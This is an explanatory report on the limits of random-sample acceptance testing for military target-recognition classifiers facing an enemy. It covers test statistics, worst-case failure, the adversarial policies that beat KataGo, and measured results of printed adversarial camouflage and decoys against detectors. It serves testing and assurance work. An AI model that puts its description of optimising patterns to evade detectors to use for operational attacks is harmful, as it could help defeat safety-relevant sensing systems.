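# What random-sample reliability tests show about military AI that faces an adversary

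## How a weapon's classifier passes a random-sample test

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and identify military objects, such as tanks or aircraft, in data from cameras, radar or other sensors. Today this software usually relies on a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers give a learning algorithm many labelled examples instead of writing the classification rules themselves, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody can tell by inspecting the finished model which inputs it will get wrong, so a buyer has to test it to find out how well it works.

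The most important trial is the acceptance test, which decides whether a buyer takes a system into service. In its common statistical form, testers draw inputs at random, count the failures, and infer how often the system would fail on further inputs of the same kind. Engineers have long judged mechanical and electronic products this way. Unlike most products, a weapon has an adversary who will try to make it fail.

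Both sides in Russia's war against Ukraine fly AI-powered drones, as Kakissis (2026) reported in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, and one Ukrainian supplier of image recognition for them used to make cameras for watching pets at home. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Smart weapons* (2026), counts more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision in use against enemy targets. The ministry says that neural networks pick out equipment and people in the image, a human operator makes the final decision on the target, and the software then locks on and steers the drone in. The lock holds even if electronic warfare cuts the radio link, but the operator can then no longer correct a mistake.

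### A drone that looks for military vehicles

The example throughout is a simplified drone with a camera and a model that classifies each image as showing a military vehicle or not. Real systems also locate the object, identify its type and track it from frame to frame, but this yes-or-no classification is enough to show how the test works.

The model can miss a military vehicle in an image, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting one where there is only, say, a tractor or a bus. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar imagery, gives the probability of detection and the probability of false alarm as the key measures. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024), which sets out the US Department of Defense's rules for testing AI-enabled systems, uses two related terms from machine learning. These are recall, the share of real targets that the model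 finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Every miss lowers recall, and every false alarm lowers precision.

A single accuracy figure that combines missed vehicles and false alarms can mislead badly. If one image in a hundred shows a military vehicle, a model that never reports anything is right 99% of the time but finds no vehicles. A model that misses 1% of vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images is also right 99% of the time, but half of its reports are wrong, because in 10,000 images it finds 99 of the 100 vehicles and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900. Testers therefore need two samples, one of images with military vehicles and one of images without, and a separate result for each.

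Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied classifiers in self-driving cars. They found that when logs show that a failure happened but not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if they try to use the logs conservatively.

Published figures for real systems are lower than the round numbers in textbook examples. Ukraine's Avengers platform detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) traces that figure to a 2025 ministry report. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate with the figure, which makes it hard to judge, because a model can always find more targets by flagging more objects.

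*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage that no public model could have trained on. The best came close to 30% in average precision. This score, out of 100, rewards finding objects and placing them correctly and penalises false reports, so it is not a hit rate. The study merged tanks and civilian cars into a single "vehicle" class, so its scores do not measure whether a detector can tell the two apart. The detectors had no training on military images, which the study concluded is still crucial.

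### The zero-failure test

The simplest acceptance test allows no failures. Let R be the model's reliability, the probability that it answers correctly on an input drawn at random from a stated population. For the miss rate, that population might be all images of military vehicles that the drone's camera would take in a given region and season.

A model's reliability, R, is the chance that it classifies one random image correctly. The chance that it gets n right in a row is R to the power n. A model with a reliability of 90% gets through ten images without an error about 35% of the time. It gets through 29 less than 5% of the time, and a worse model would do so even less often. So when a model classifies 29 random images correctly, the buyer has fairly good grounds to think that its reliability is above 90%.

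To turn this into a plan, the buyer picks the reliability R that the model must show and a confidence level C, commonly 95%. The remainder, 1 − C, is the risk the buyer will run of passing a model that falls short. The test must be long enough that a model with reliability of only R would survive it with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

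n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or about −2.996. The rest is division and rounding up.

| Reliability to show | Highest failure rate allowed | ln(0.05) / ln(R) | Trials needed, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 28.4 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 298.1 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many trials, which soon limits how much reliability a test can show in practice. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. Human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars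 kill no more often, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

The test gives the buyer a confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at the chosen confidence. After 299 correct answers, the bound is 1% at 95% confidence. The model may be far better, since a perfect model would produce the same record. The 95% describes the procedure. If buyers ran the 299-image test on many models that each failed more than 1% of the time, no more than about one in twenty would pass. It is not the probability that this particular model meets the standard because, as Kalra and Paddock explain, once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the bound or does not.

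One error in 299 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A test planned to allow one error needs 473 trials to keep the bound at 1%.

The strict test can also reject a supplier's good model. A model with 99.9% reliability makes one-tenth of the errors that a 99% standard permits, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 299 trials and so failing the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore limits both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one when it calculates how many test cases to run.

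The formula contains no term for the number of possible images, so 299 are enough for the 1% bound even though a drone's camera could produce more different pictures than anyone could store. So small a sample is enough because the images are drawn at random, and the bound holds only when the conditions for random drawing are met.

### What the result rests on

**The inputs come from the population of interest.** Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the standard term operational profile for the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use. Acceptance testing in their sense draws its cases from that profile. Debug testing, which hunts for faults to repair, generally ignores it. Their definition of the failure probability, written for driving scenarios, carries over to images:

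failure probability = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. Each error counts in proportion to how often its input occurs. A random-sample test estimates only the average-case reliability, which is one minus this quantity. A model can fail on every picture of some kind and still score above 99% if such pictures are rare.

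A test can accurately measure a classifier's performance on the sampled population and still mislead a buyer if the weapon will face a different mix of cases. In the footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, 2,662 of the 3,316 frames came from cameras on the ground in Norway and only 654 from drones in France. Further training on civilian drone footage improved the detectors' results on the drone frames but worsened them on the ground frames. Because most frames were ground frames, the overall score fell. A buyer who used the overall score to choose a model for a drone would have picked the version that did worse on drone frames. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution expected in operation.

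The DoD manual addresses part of the problem with an independent test dataset that must represent operational conditions. Testers withhold this dataset from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to the test images and get a score that doesn't predict its performance on new ones.

**The trials are independent.** Multiplying R by itself n times is legitimate only if success on one image does not make success on the next more likely. Video breaks this rule at once. The 3,316 frames in the military footage came from 80 videos, and neighbouring frames show the same vehicle in the same light. A model that recognises it in one frame will very probably recognise it in the next, so 299 frames from one clip may be worth little more than a single trial. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the classifier as one trial, rather than each camera sample, and even then call the assumption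 "only approximate, at best", because successive decisions may depend on one another. Testers can reduce the problem by taking one image per vehicle and flight, which makes 299 trials a good deal more expensive than it sounds. (Errors that many drones share because they carry the same model are a separate matter.)

**The test assumes that the system does not change.** The bound applies only to the version tested. Zhao and colleagues warn that a constant failure probability may not hold after a software update or in a changing environment. Battlefield software changes often. For example, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence constantly adds new images to a training set of 5 million labelled frames. A model retrained on those images may well be better, but the old trials do not prove it. Moving a model to other hardware can also alter it, so the DoD manual has evaluators consider the effects of compressing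 or converting it.

**Nobody selects inputs in response to the system.** Rain, snow and mud make pictures harder to classify, and a tree may hide half a tank, but none of these depends on what the model gets wrong. Inputs that arise without anyone trying to make the system fail are natural inputs. In the formula, Op(x) therefore does not depend on I(x). An enemy who finds inputs on which the model fails can make them common, and Op(x) then depends on I(x).

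Better sampling and repeated testing can largely meet the first three conditions, though they take more resources. The last condition depends on what the enemy does, so no sampling plan can guarantee it. The rest of this report examines how much a passed test is still worth when that condition fails. Part of the answer concerns worst-case reliability, the system's behaviour on the most damaging input that a specified adversary can produce.

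### Terms for what an enemy does

A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon or sensor fail. A contested environment is one in which an enemy acts to degrade a system's sensors, data or decisions.

- Evasion means changing what a fielded model senses so that it gives a wrong output, for instance by altering the look of a tank.
- Jamming drowns a signal in noise, as when a transmitter overwhelms a drone's satellite navigation.
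- Spoofing replaces a signal with a false one that looks genuine, so that the drone computes a wrong position without any sign of a fault.
- Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST's guide to such attacks, give the example of a small square of white pixels.

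A red team is a group authorised to attack a system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. Its members choose inputs they expect the model to fail on, so their success rate is not an estimate of R and does not belong in the formula above.

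## What changes when an enemy chooses the inputs

The test with 299 random images puts an upper bound on how often the drone's model misses military vehicles, on average, across the sampled population. An enemy tank crew needs only one change to its own tank's appearance that makes the model miss it, and the test does not show whether such a change exists.

### Average-case and worst-case failure

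The average-case failure rate, p, is the failure probability defined earlier, which is the chance of an error (I(x) = 1) on an input drawn at random from Op.

To define worst-case failure, the tester must also state what the enemy can do. Let S(x) be the set of all inputs that the enemy can turn x into. If x is a picture of a bare tank, S(x) might contain every picture of that tank from the same angle under any netting the crew owns. The worst case for x is

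W(x) = max I(x′), taken over all x′ in S(x)

W(x) is 1 if at least one change available to the enemy produces an error, and 0 otherwise. The average of W(x) over the population is the worst-case failure rate, the share of encounters in which such a change exists.

The enemy can always leave the input x unchanged, so x belongs to S(x) and the worst-case rate is never lower than p. The gap between the two rates depends on the model and on S. It is zero if the enemy can change nothing, but a model with a very low p may still fail in every encounter if the enemy can change a great deal.

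Suppose the model fails on tanks with one particular pattern of stripes, and such images make up one-millionth of the population. The probability that 299 random images include none of them is

(1 − 0.000001)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.9997

The tester will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Ruling out a failure this rare with a random test would take about three million images. An enemy who knows the pattern that causes the failure can paint it on every tank, and the model will miss all of them. But the enemy has to find the pattern first, which would take a million random guesses on average. A rare failure therefore does little harm until someone has a better way to search for it.

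### The failure rate in the field

The buyer wants to know how often the drone will fail in actual use, where the enemy interferes with some encounters and not with others. Let a be the share of encounters under countermeasures, and q the failure rate in those encounters. Then

fielded failure rate = (1 − a)p + aq

Take a model that misses 1% of vehicles in natural conditions (p = 0.01). Suppose that the enemy uses countermeasures in 30% of encounters (a = 0.3) and that the model then misses 60% of vehicles (q = 0.6). These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

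0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.007 + 0.18 = 0.187

The drone misses nearly 19% of vehicles, although its model met a 1% miss-rate standard. About 96% of the misses come from encounters with countermeasures, so even a model that never failed in natural conditions would miss 18% of vehicles.

| Share of encounters under countermeasures (a) | Failure rate under countermeasures (q) | Fielded failure rate if p = 1% |
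|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1.0% |
| 5% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.7% |
| 30% | 60% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 36.4% |

The buyer cannot learn from the acceptance test which row applies. The probability that a model gets all 299 natural images right is (1 − p)²⁹⁹. Neither a nor q appears in that expression, so a perfect score is just as likely when q is 1% as when it is 100%. The test bounds only p. The buyer has to get a and q from other sources, such as intelligence about the enemy and red-team trials, and then combine them with the test result in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is fit for a stated use.

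The value of a is not fixed either. An enemy that notices a countermeasure works will use it more often, so a high q tends to raise a. The rate q can be lower than the worst-case failure rate in the same encounters, because the enemy may not find the change that works or may lack the resources to make it. How close q comes to the worst case depends largely on how well the enemy can search.

### Searching for failures instead of waiting for them

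A guided search can find failures far faster than random testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in a pair of simulators. In one, a model drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a model had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. The tester could choose the starting condition of each run, or episode, which was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid.

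Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict how likely a controller was to fail from a given starting condition. The finished controllers failed so rarely that this model would have had almost no failures to learn from. The median humanoid controller fell once in about 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. The researchers instead used records from training, when earlier versions of the same controller had failed much more often. They assumed that those failures were related to the finished controller's failures.

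The search then drew a random batch of starting conditions, 1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid. It ran only the condition with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with a new batch until a run failed.

| Median over five controllers | Random testing | Guided search | Fewer episodes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Humanoid: episodes to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |

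Random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall by the humanoid, while guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester using random tests would have had to run more episodes than were used to train the controller.

An enemy could search in a similar way, though it would rarely have the training records. The speed-up also depends on the finished controller failing in ways similar to those of its predecessors. If it fails in new ways, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong places.

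#### Getting the average back

A guided search deliberately picks hard cases, so its raw failure rate is much too high as an estimate of p. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance weighting, a standard method in statistics. If the tester draws inputs from a distribution g instead of the natural distribution Op, each result gets the weight

w(x) = Op(x) / g(x)

and the estimate of p is the average of w(x) · I(x) over all the trials. The weights work because g cancels out:

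∫ g(x) · [Op(x) / g(x)] · I(x) dx = ∫ Op(x) · I(x) dx = p

If 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 10% of those and never elsewhere, its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who runs half of 1,000 episodes on hairpin tracks will see about 50 crashes, a raw rate of 5%. Hairpin tracks are 50 times as common in this test as among all tracks, so the tester corrects for this by weighting each crash by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 50 crashes then count as about 1 crash in 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate of 0.1%.

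With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes for a 95% chance of estimating p to within a factor of three, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. The method is only safe if g gives a nonzero probability to every input on which the model might fail. If the predictor badly underestimates the chance of one kind of failure, a limited test will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

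The weighted result is still an average-case figure. The weights count each failure as often as it would occur naturally, but an enemy tries to make failures more frequent. In the example, an opponent who could send the car to a hairpin every time would make it fail 10% of the time, a hundred times the weighted estimate. Uesato and colleagues also restricted their searches to the kinds of input the controllers had trained on, and a real enemy has no reason to keep to that restriction.

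### Beating Go programs that no human can beat

Go is a favourable place to test whether a good enough model has no weak spots left to find. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. The best programs are far stronger than human players, and they learn by playing against themselves, so they have faced a skilled opponent from the start.

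In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could make only legal moves. During training it could run KataGo's neural network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

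The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. When they ran the attack again, the new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it.

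More search helped KataGo only a little. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, but the ring attack won 97% of games at that setting. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

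The attacker was a poor Go player. It lost to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often reversed only one move before it lost the ring. A weapon's operator who relied on the model's confidence for warning would get no help in a case like this. Many people had played against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

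#### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again with a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the attacker. They also built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network does. The table gives the main results of both studies.

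| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | same attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | same attacker, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, new attacks added to training | new ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
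| KataGo after nine rounds | last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | original attacker, adapted | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. The defences did make attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the attacker's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research team's plain-language summary. The separately trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defended program, but it hardly ever won once that program searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring. It won 91% of games against the December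 2023 network at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

Later work has narrowed the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, describes a network that mixes transformer layers with conventional ones. From openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker succeeded in 70% of games against a conventional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they trained no new attacker against the mixed network, and every earlier defence had looked good until someone trained a new attacker against it. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, that the champion Ke Jie had told a livestream audience that people can now beat top Go programs by pretending to play badly. He gave no new test results, and his description closely matches the attack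 that Wang and colleagues had published, so he may only have been repeating their finding.

A drone's enemy would find some of this harder, because Wang and colleagues could play against their target as often as they liked. An enemy can do that only with a captured or stolen copy, or with a close substitute. Without further training, their attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. An enemy that learns a general weakness from one system may therefore exploit it in another that it has never examined.

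### How close the nearest error is

Part of the reason why accurate models remain open to attack may lie in the geometry of images. Treat an image as a point in space, with one coordinate for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 150,528 coordinates. Suppose that the natural inputs are one clean picture plus random noise, and that the noise in each coordinate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the model is wrong about everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from the clean picture. Only the noise in the direction of that boundary can cause an error, so the average-case failure rate is

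p = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A failure rate of 1% puts the boundary at d = 2.33σ. The noise moves a typical picture much further than that, by about σ times the square root of 150,528, or 388σ. It rarely causes an error because it spreads over all the coordinates and very little of it points towards the boundary. An enemy can put the whole change in that one direction, and then needs a change less than a hundredth as large.

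Improving average reliability moves the boundary away very slowly. If the failure rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the distance to the boundary, d, grows only from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Although the model fails ten thousand times less often, the change an enemy has to make is only about twice as big.

By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other shape of error region would do better. If errors make up 1% of such inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error. In 2018 and 2019, Justin Gilmer, Nic Ford, Alhussein Fawzi, Saeed Mahloujifar and their respective co-authors published versions of this argument for different input distributions.

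The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Real photographs of vehicles do not follow a normal distribution around one picture, and the result carries over only if their true distribution has a similar geometry, which is hard to establish. The argument also assumes that the enemy can adjust every pixel separately and is limited only by the total size of the change. A crew with paint and netting cannot adjust every pixel, but it can make much larger changes to the parts of the picture it controls. Finally, the theorem shows that an error is nearby but not how to find it. Where the assumptions hold, average-case and worst-case failure are linked, because a model can keep its errors far from ordinary inputs only by making extremely few of them.

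### When the better test score belongs to the more fragile model

Some models gain accuracy by relying on cues that an enemy can easily disturb. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives a simple mathematical case in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The following example uses the same idea with invented numbers.

A model can judge a picture by 100 faint, independent cues of colour and texture. Each cue averages +0.25 for military vehicles and −0.25 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1. A single cue is right 60% of the time, but the average of the 100 cues is right 99.4% of the time. The picture also has one strong cue, the outline of the gun, which is right 95% of the time and which small changes do not affect.

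An enemy who can lower each faint cue by 0.5, half of its random spread, changes the cue's average from +0.25 to −0.25. The model that relies on the faint cues then recognises only 0.6% of vehicles, while the model that relies on the gun still recognises 95%. In this example, any model that scores above 95% on natural images must rely at least partly on the faint cues.

| | Misses, natural images | Misses under countermeasures | Fielded miss rate if a = 0.3 |
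|---|---|---|---|
| Model using faint cues | 0.6% | 99.4% | 30% |
| Model using the gun outline | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The second system misses fewer vehicles in the field when the enemy uses countermeasures in more than about 4.4% of encounters. But a buyer who ranks these two bids by test score will choose the first, and a 99% standard would exclude the second.

Real models do not always have to give up ordinary performance to resist attack. Tseng and colleagues note that Go has no fundamental trade-off between the two, because a perfect player would also be impossible to exploit. In practice, defensive training can still weaken ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues accepted that this might happen when they devoted 18% of training games to the attacker in their nine-round defence, whereas KataGo's developer had kept the share of special positions small to protect its normal strength. The mixed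 network of Ju and colleagues won 61% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the conventional design, and also resisted the ring attack better. A high test score therefore does not prove that a model is fragile, and the buyer has to measure resistance to attack separately.

Random tests may not even show which bids are more reliable when no enemy chooses the inputs. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, 36 had not failed once by the end of random testing, so the test could not distinguish among them. Guided search quickly exposed the weak ones and led to a choice that failed less than a third as often as the choice based on random testing.

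### Stating what the enemy can really do

Every worst-case figure depends on S(x), and researchers have often chosen this set for convenience. In much of the work on image classifiers, the attacker receives a random image and may change each pixel only by an amount a person would hardly notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that such rules rarely match any real security problem. Their example of a real attacker is someone who illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture or films a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers can see the change but do not mind it.

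Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom for an attacker, and most of them have a rough military counterpart:

- The attacker must start from a given input and make changes that no human can detect. It is hard to think of a tank crew that has to work under this rule.
- The attacker must start from a given input but may change it visibly, as long as the content stays the same. A crew that has to hide one particular tank where it stands is in this position.
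- The attacker may present anything that does not look suspicious to a person. This matters if an operator reviews the images before a strike.
- The attacker may present anything that still does a certain job. A tank has to drive and shoot, but it need not look like any tank in the training data.
- The attacker may present anything at all, as with a decoy whose only purpose is to draw fire.

They also ask what the attacker knows about the model, how often the attacker can try inputs on it, and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or any wrong one. An attacker hiding a tank can use any answer other than "military vehicle". If the attacker could hide the tank more easily without a classification error, such as by driving it into a barn, a test of the classifier leaves out part of the threat.

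The objection applies to evidence of weakness as well as evidence of robustness. A model that fails under tiny changes to every pixel may be safe from an enemy who can only use paint, and even a model certified to withstand those changes may fail when the crew ties branches to the turret. So the buyer needs to write down the enemy's real options before anyone measures q.

It also matters whether the enemy can adapt its attack to the defender's model. Gilmer and colleagues note that any attack procedure that does not depend on that model produces a fixed distribution of inputs. A tester can draw a random sample from that distribution, and the formula for the zero-failure test then gives a valid bound on q for that procedure. The bound no longer holds once the enemy adapts. When Wang and colleagues tested the original ring attacker against KataGo's May 2023 network, it lost all 50 games with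 KataGo searching 32 visits per move. If those games count as independent trials, its success rate was below 6% with 95% confidence. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching 4,096 visits per move.

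## Camouflage, patterned paint and decoys

A tank crew that paints or covers its vehicle must choose one appearance before it knows where a drone will come from. That appearance has to work despite mud, shadow and changing distance. Researchers have measured how well printed patterns work under such conditions, mostly on cars, road signs and people. Armies have tried cruder methods in the field, but almost no measurements of those methods have been published.

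### How researchers design a pattern

A detector gives each candidate object in a picture a confidence score, and the system reports the object if the score is above a threshold. To find a pattern that lowers the score, researchers place a trial pattern on the object in many pictures and use an optimisation program to adjust it step by step. A pattern tuned to a single picture usually fails in others, so the program varies the angle, distance and lighting and lowers the average score across all of them. The researchers also restrict the pattern to colours a printer can reproduce, then print it or paint it on.

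The worst-case failure rate defined earlier assumes that the enemy can pick the most damaging change for each picture separately, but a painted vehicle wears the same pattern in all of them. Let I(x, P) be 1 if the model misses the vehicle in view x when it carries pattern P, and 0 if the model finds it. Then

max over P of [average of I(x, P) over all views x] ≤ average over all views x of [max over P of I(x, P)]

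The left side is the highest miss rate a crew can achieve with one pattern, and the right side is the worst-case rate. Suppose one pattern defeats the model only from the front, another defeats it only from the side, and drones approach equally often from both directions. Each pattern works half the time, but the worst-case rate is 100% because one of the two would have worked in every encounter. A worst-case rate calculated picture by picture can therefore overstate the miss rate that paint can achieve. Nets and branches fall somewhere in between because a crew can rearrange them between flights.

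### Which error each trick aims at

An enemy that hides a real vehicle raises the model's miss rate. Disguising the vehicle as something else can also raise it, but only if the misidentification affects the model's task. If a drone only has to detect military vehicles, mistaking a tank for a tractor is an error, but mistaking it for an armoured personnel carrier is not.

A decoy is a false target that looks real, and it raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose an area holds 100 military vehicles and 100 inflatable copies, and the model detects 99 of the vehicles but mistakes 80 of the copies for real ones. About 45% of its reports are wrong, even if it never mistakes a tractor for a tank. The acceptance test would not have revealed this problem, because its sample of images without military vehicles contained tractors and buses but no inflatable tanks, unless somebody had thought to include them.

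Raising the threshold rejects more decoys but also misses more of the camouflaged vehicles whose scores have dropped, and lowering it does the reverse. An enemy that uses both camouflage and decoys therefore gains something wherever the buyer sets the threshold.

### Cars seen from above

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) ran the experiment closest to the example of a drone with a camera. They trained a detector on overhead pictures of cars and designed patterns to fool it, using full knowledge of its inner workings. One pattern was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres that covered much of the car's roof. Another was a set of strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide.

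When Woo and Lee pasted the patterns into existing pictures, the ground strips lowered the detector's score by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof pattern. The researchers then printed both patterns on coated paper and filmed cars from about 40 metres up. In this test, the roof pattern lowered the score by between 66% and 80%, while the ground strips lowered it by only 25% in one series and 57% in another. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the roof pattern's more consistent visibility. From a drone at 60 metres, the roof pattern was less dependable, lowering the score by 79% in one series but only 25% in another.

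These percentages are not miss rates, because whether the detector misses a car depends on the score threshold. A car whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.25 is missed if the threshold is 0.5 but detected if it is 0.2. The digital and physical figures were also averaged slightly differently, so only large differences between them are informative. The films supplied 7,351 frames but showed only three cars in two places, so the number of independent trials is far smaller.

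### What gets lost in printing

A camouflage pattern that covers a whole vehicle can lose only a little of its effectiveness when it moves from simulation to a physical object. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage in a driving simulator and then applied it to a 1:18 scale model car. They counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. Depending on the group of detectors, the camouflage succeeded in 77% to 82% of pictures in the simulator and 66% to 73% of pictures of the model car. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The results for a model car may not hold for a full-sized truck that has driven through a field.

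Digital tests can also mislead a buyer about which defence to choose. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a shirt and trousers from cloth printed with a pattern, then filmed two people turning in circles in them. The clothes hid the wearer from an ordinary detector in 96% of frames. Against nine versions of the detector, each with a different defence, they still hid the wearer in 65% to 98% of frames. Jedi, a program that finds suspiciously irregular parts of a picture and paints over them, was the most successful defence in the simulated trial but came fifth of the nine against the real clothes.

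In the same experiment, as with the Go programs, a defense that worked against one attack failed against another designed to beat it. One of the nine detectors had been trained on attacked images. Clothes designed to fool an ordinary detector fooled this one in only 5% of frames, but clothes designed to fool this one succeeded in 77%. A buyer who had tested only the first set of clothes would have thought the problem was solved.

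Other physical trials have gone worse for the attacker. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested patterns against a detector of people in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, with funding from the US Air Force's research office. In digital tests, their best pattern cut the detector's average precision, the score out of 100 described earlier, from 100 to 16. They then showed the patterns on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of people, which kept the pose and lighting constant. Between two and nine metres, the effect tended to fade with distance, but with large jumps that Bagley and colleagues could not fully explain. When real people carried the patterns and moved about, the detector still found them in most positions.

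Bagley and colleagues also physically tested the patterns on detectors they had not designed them for, and wrote that the results "were not good enough to be reported". If other teams leave out such failures without saying so, the published success rates overstate how well printed patterns work.

Colour is another weak point of adversarial camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes patterns that resemble ordinary military splinter camouflage. The best pattern lowered a detector's average precision on computer-generated people from 70 to 26. Recolouring the same shapes largely cancelled the effect. The team did not print the patterns and does not claim that they work physically. If the effect depends so closely on exact colours, then dust, fading and evening light may weaken it.

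### Patterns that work only from some places

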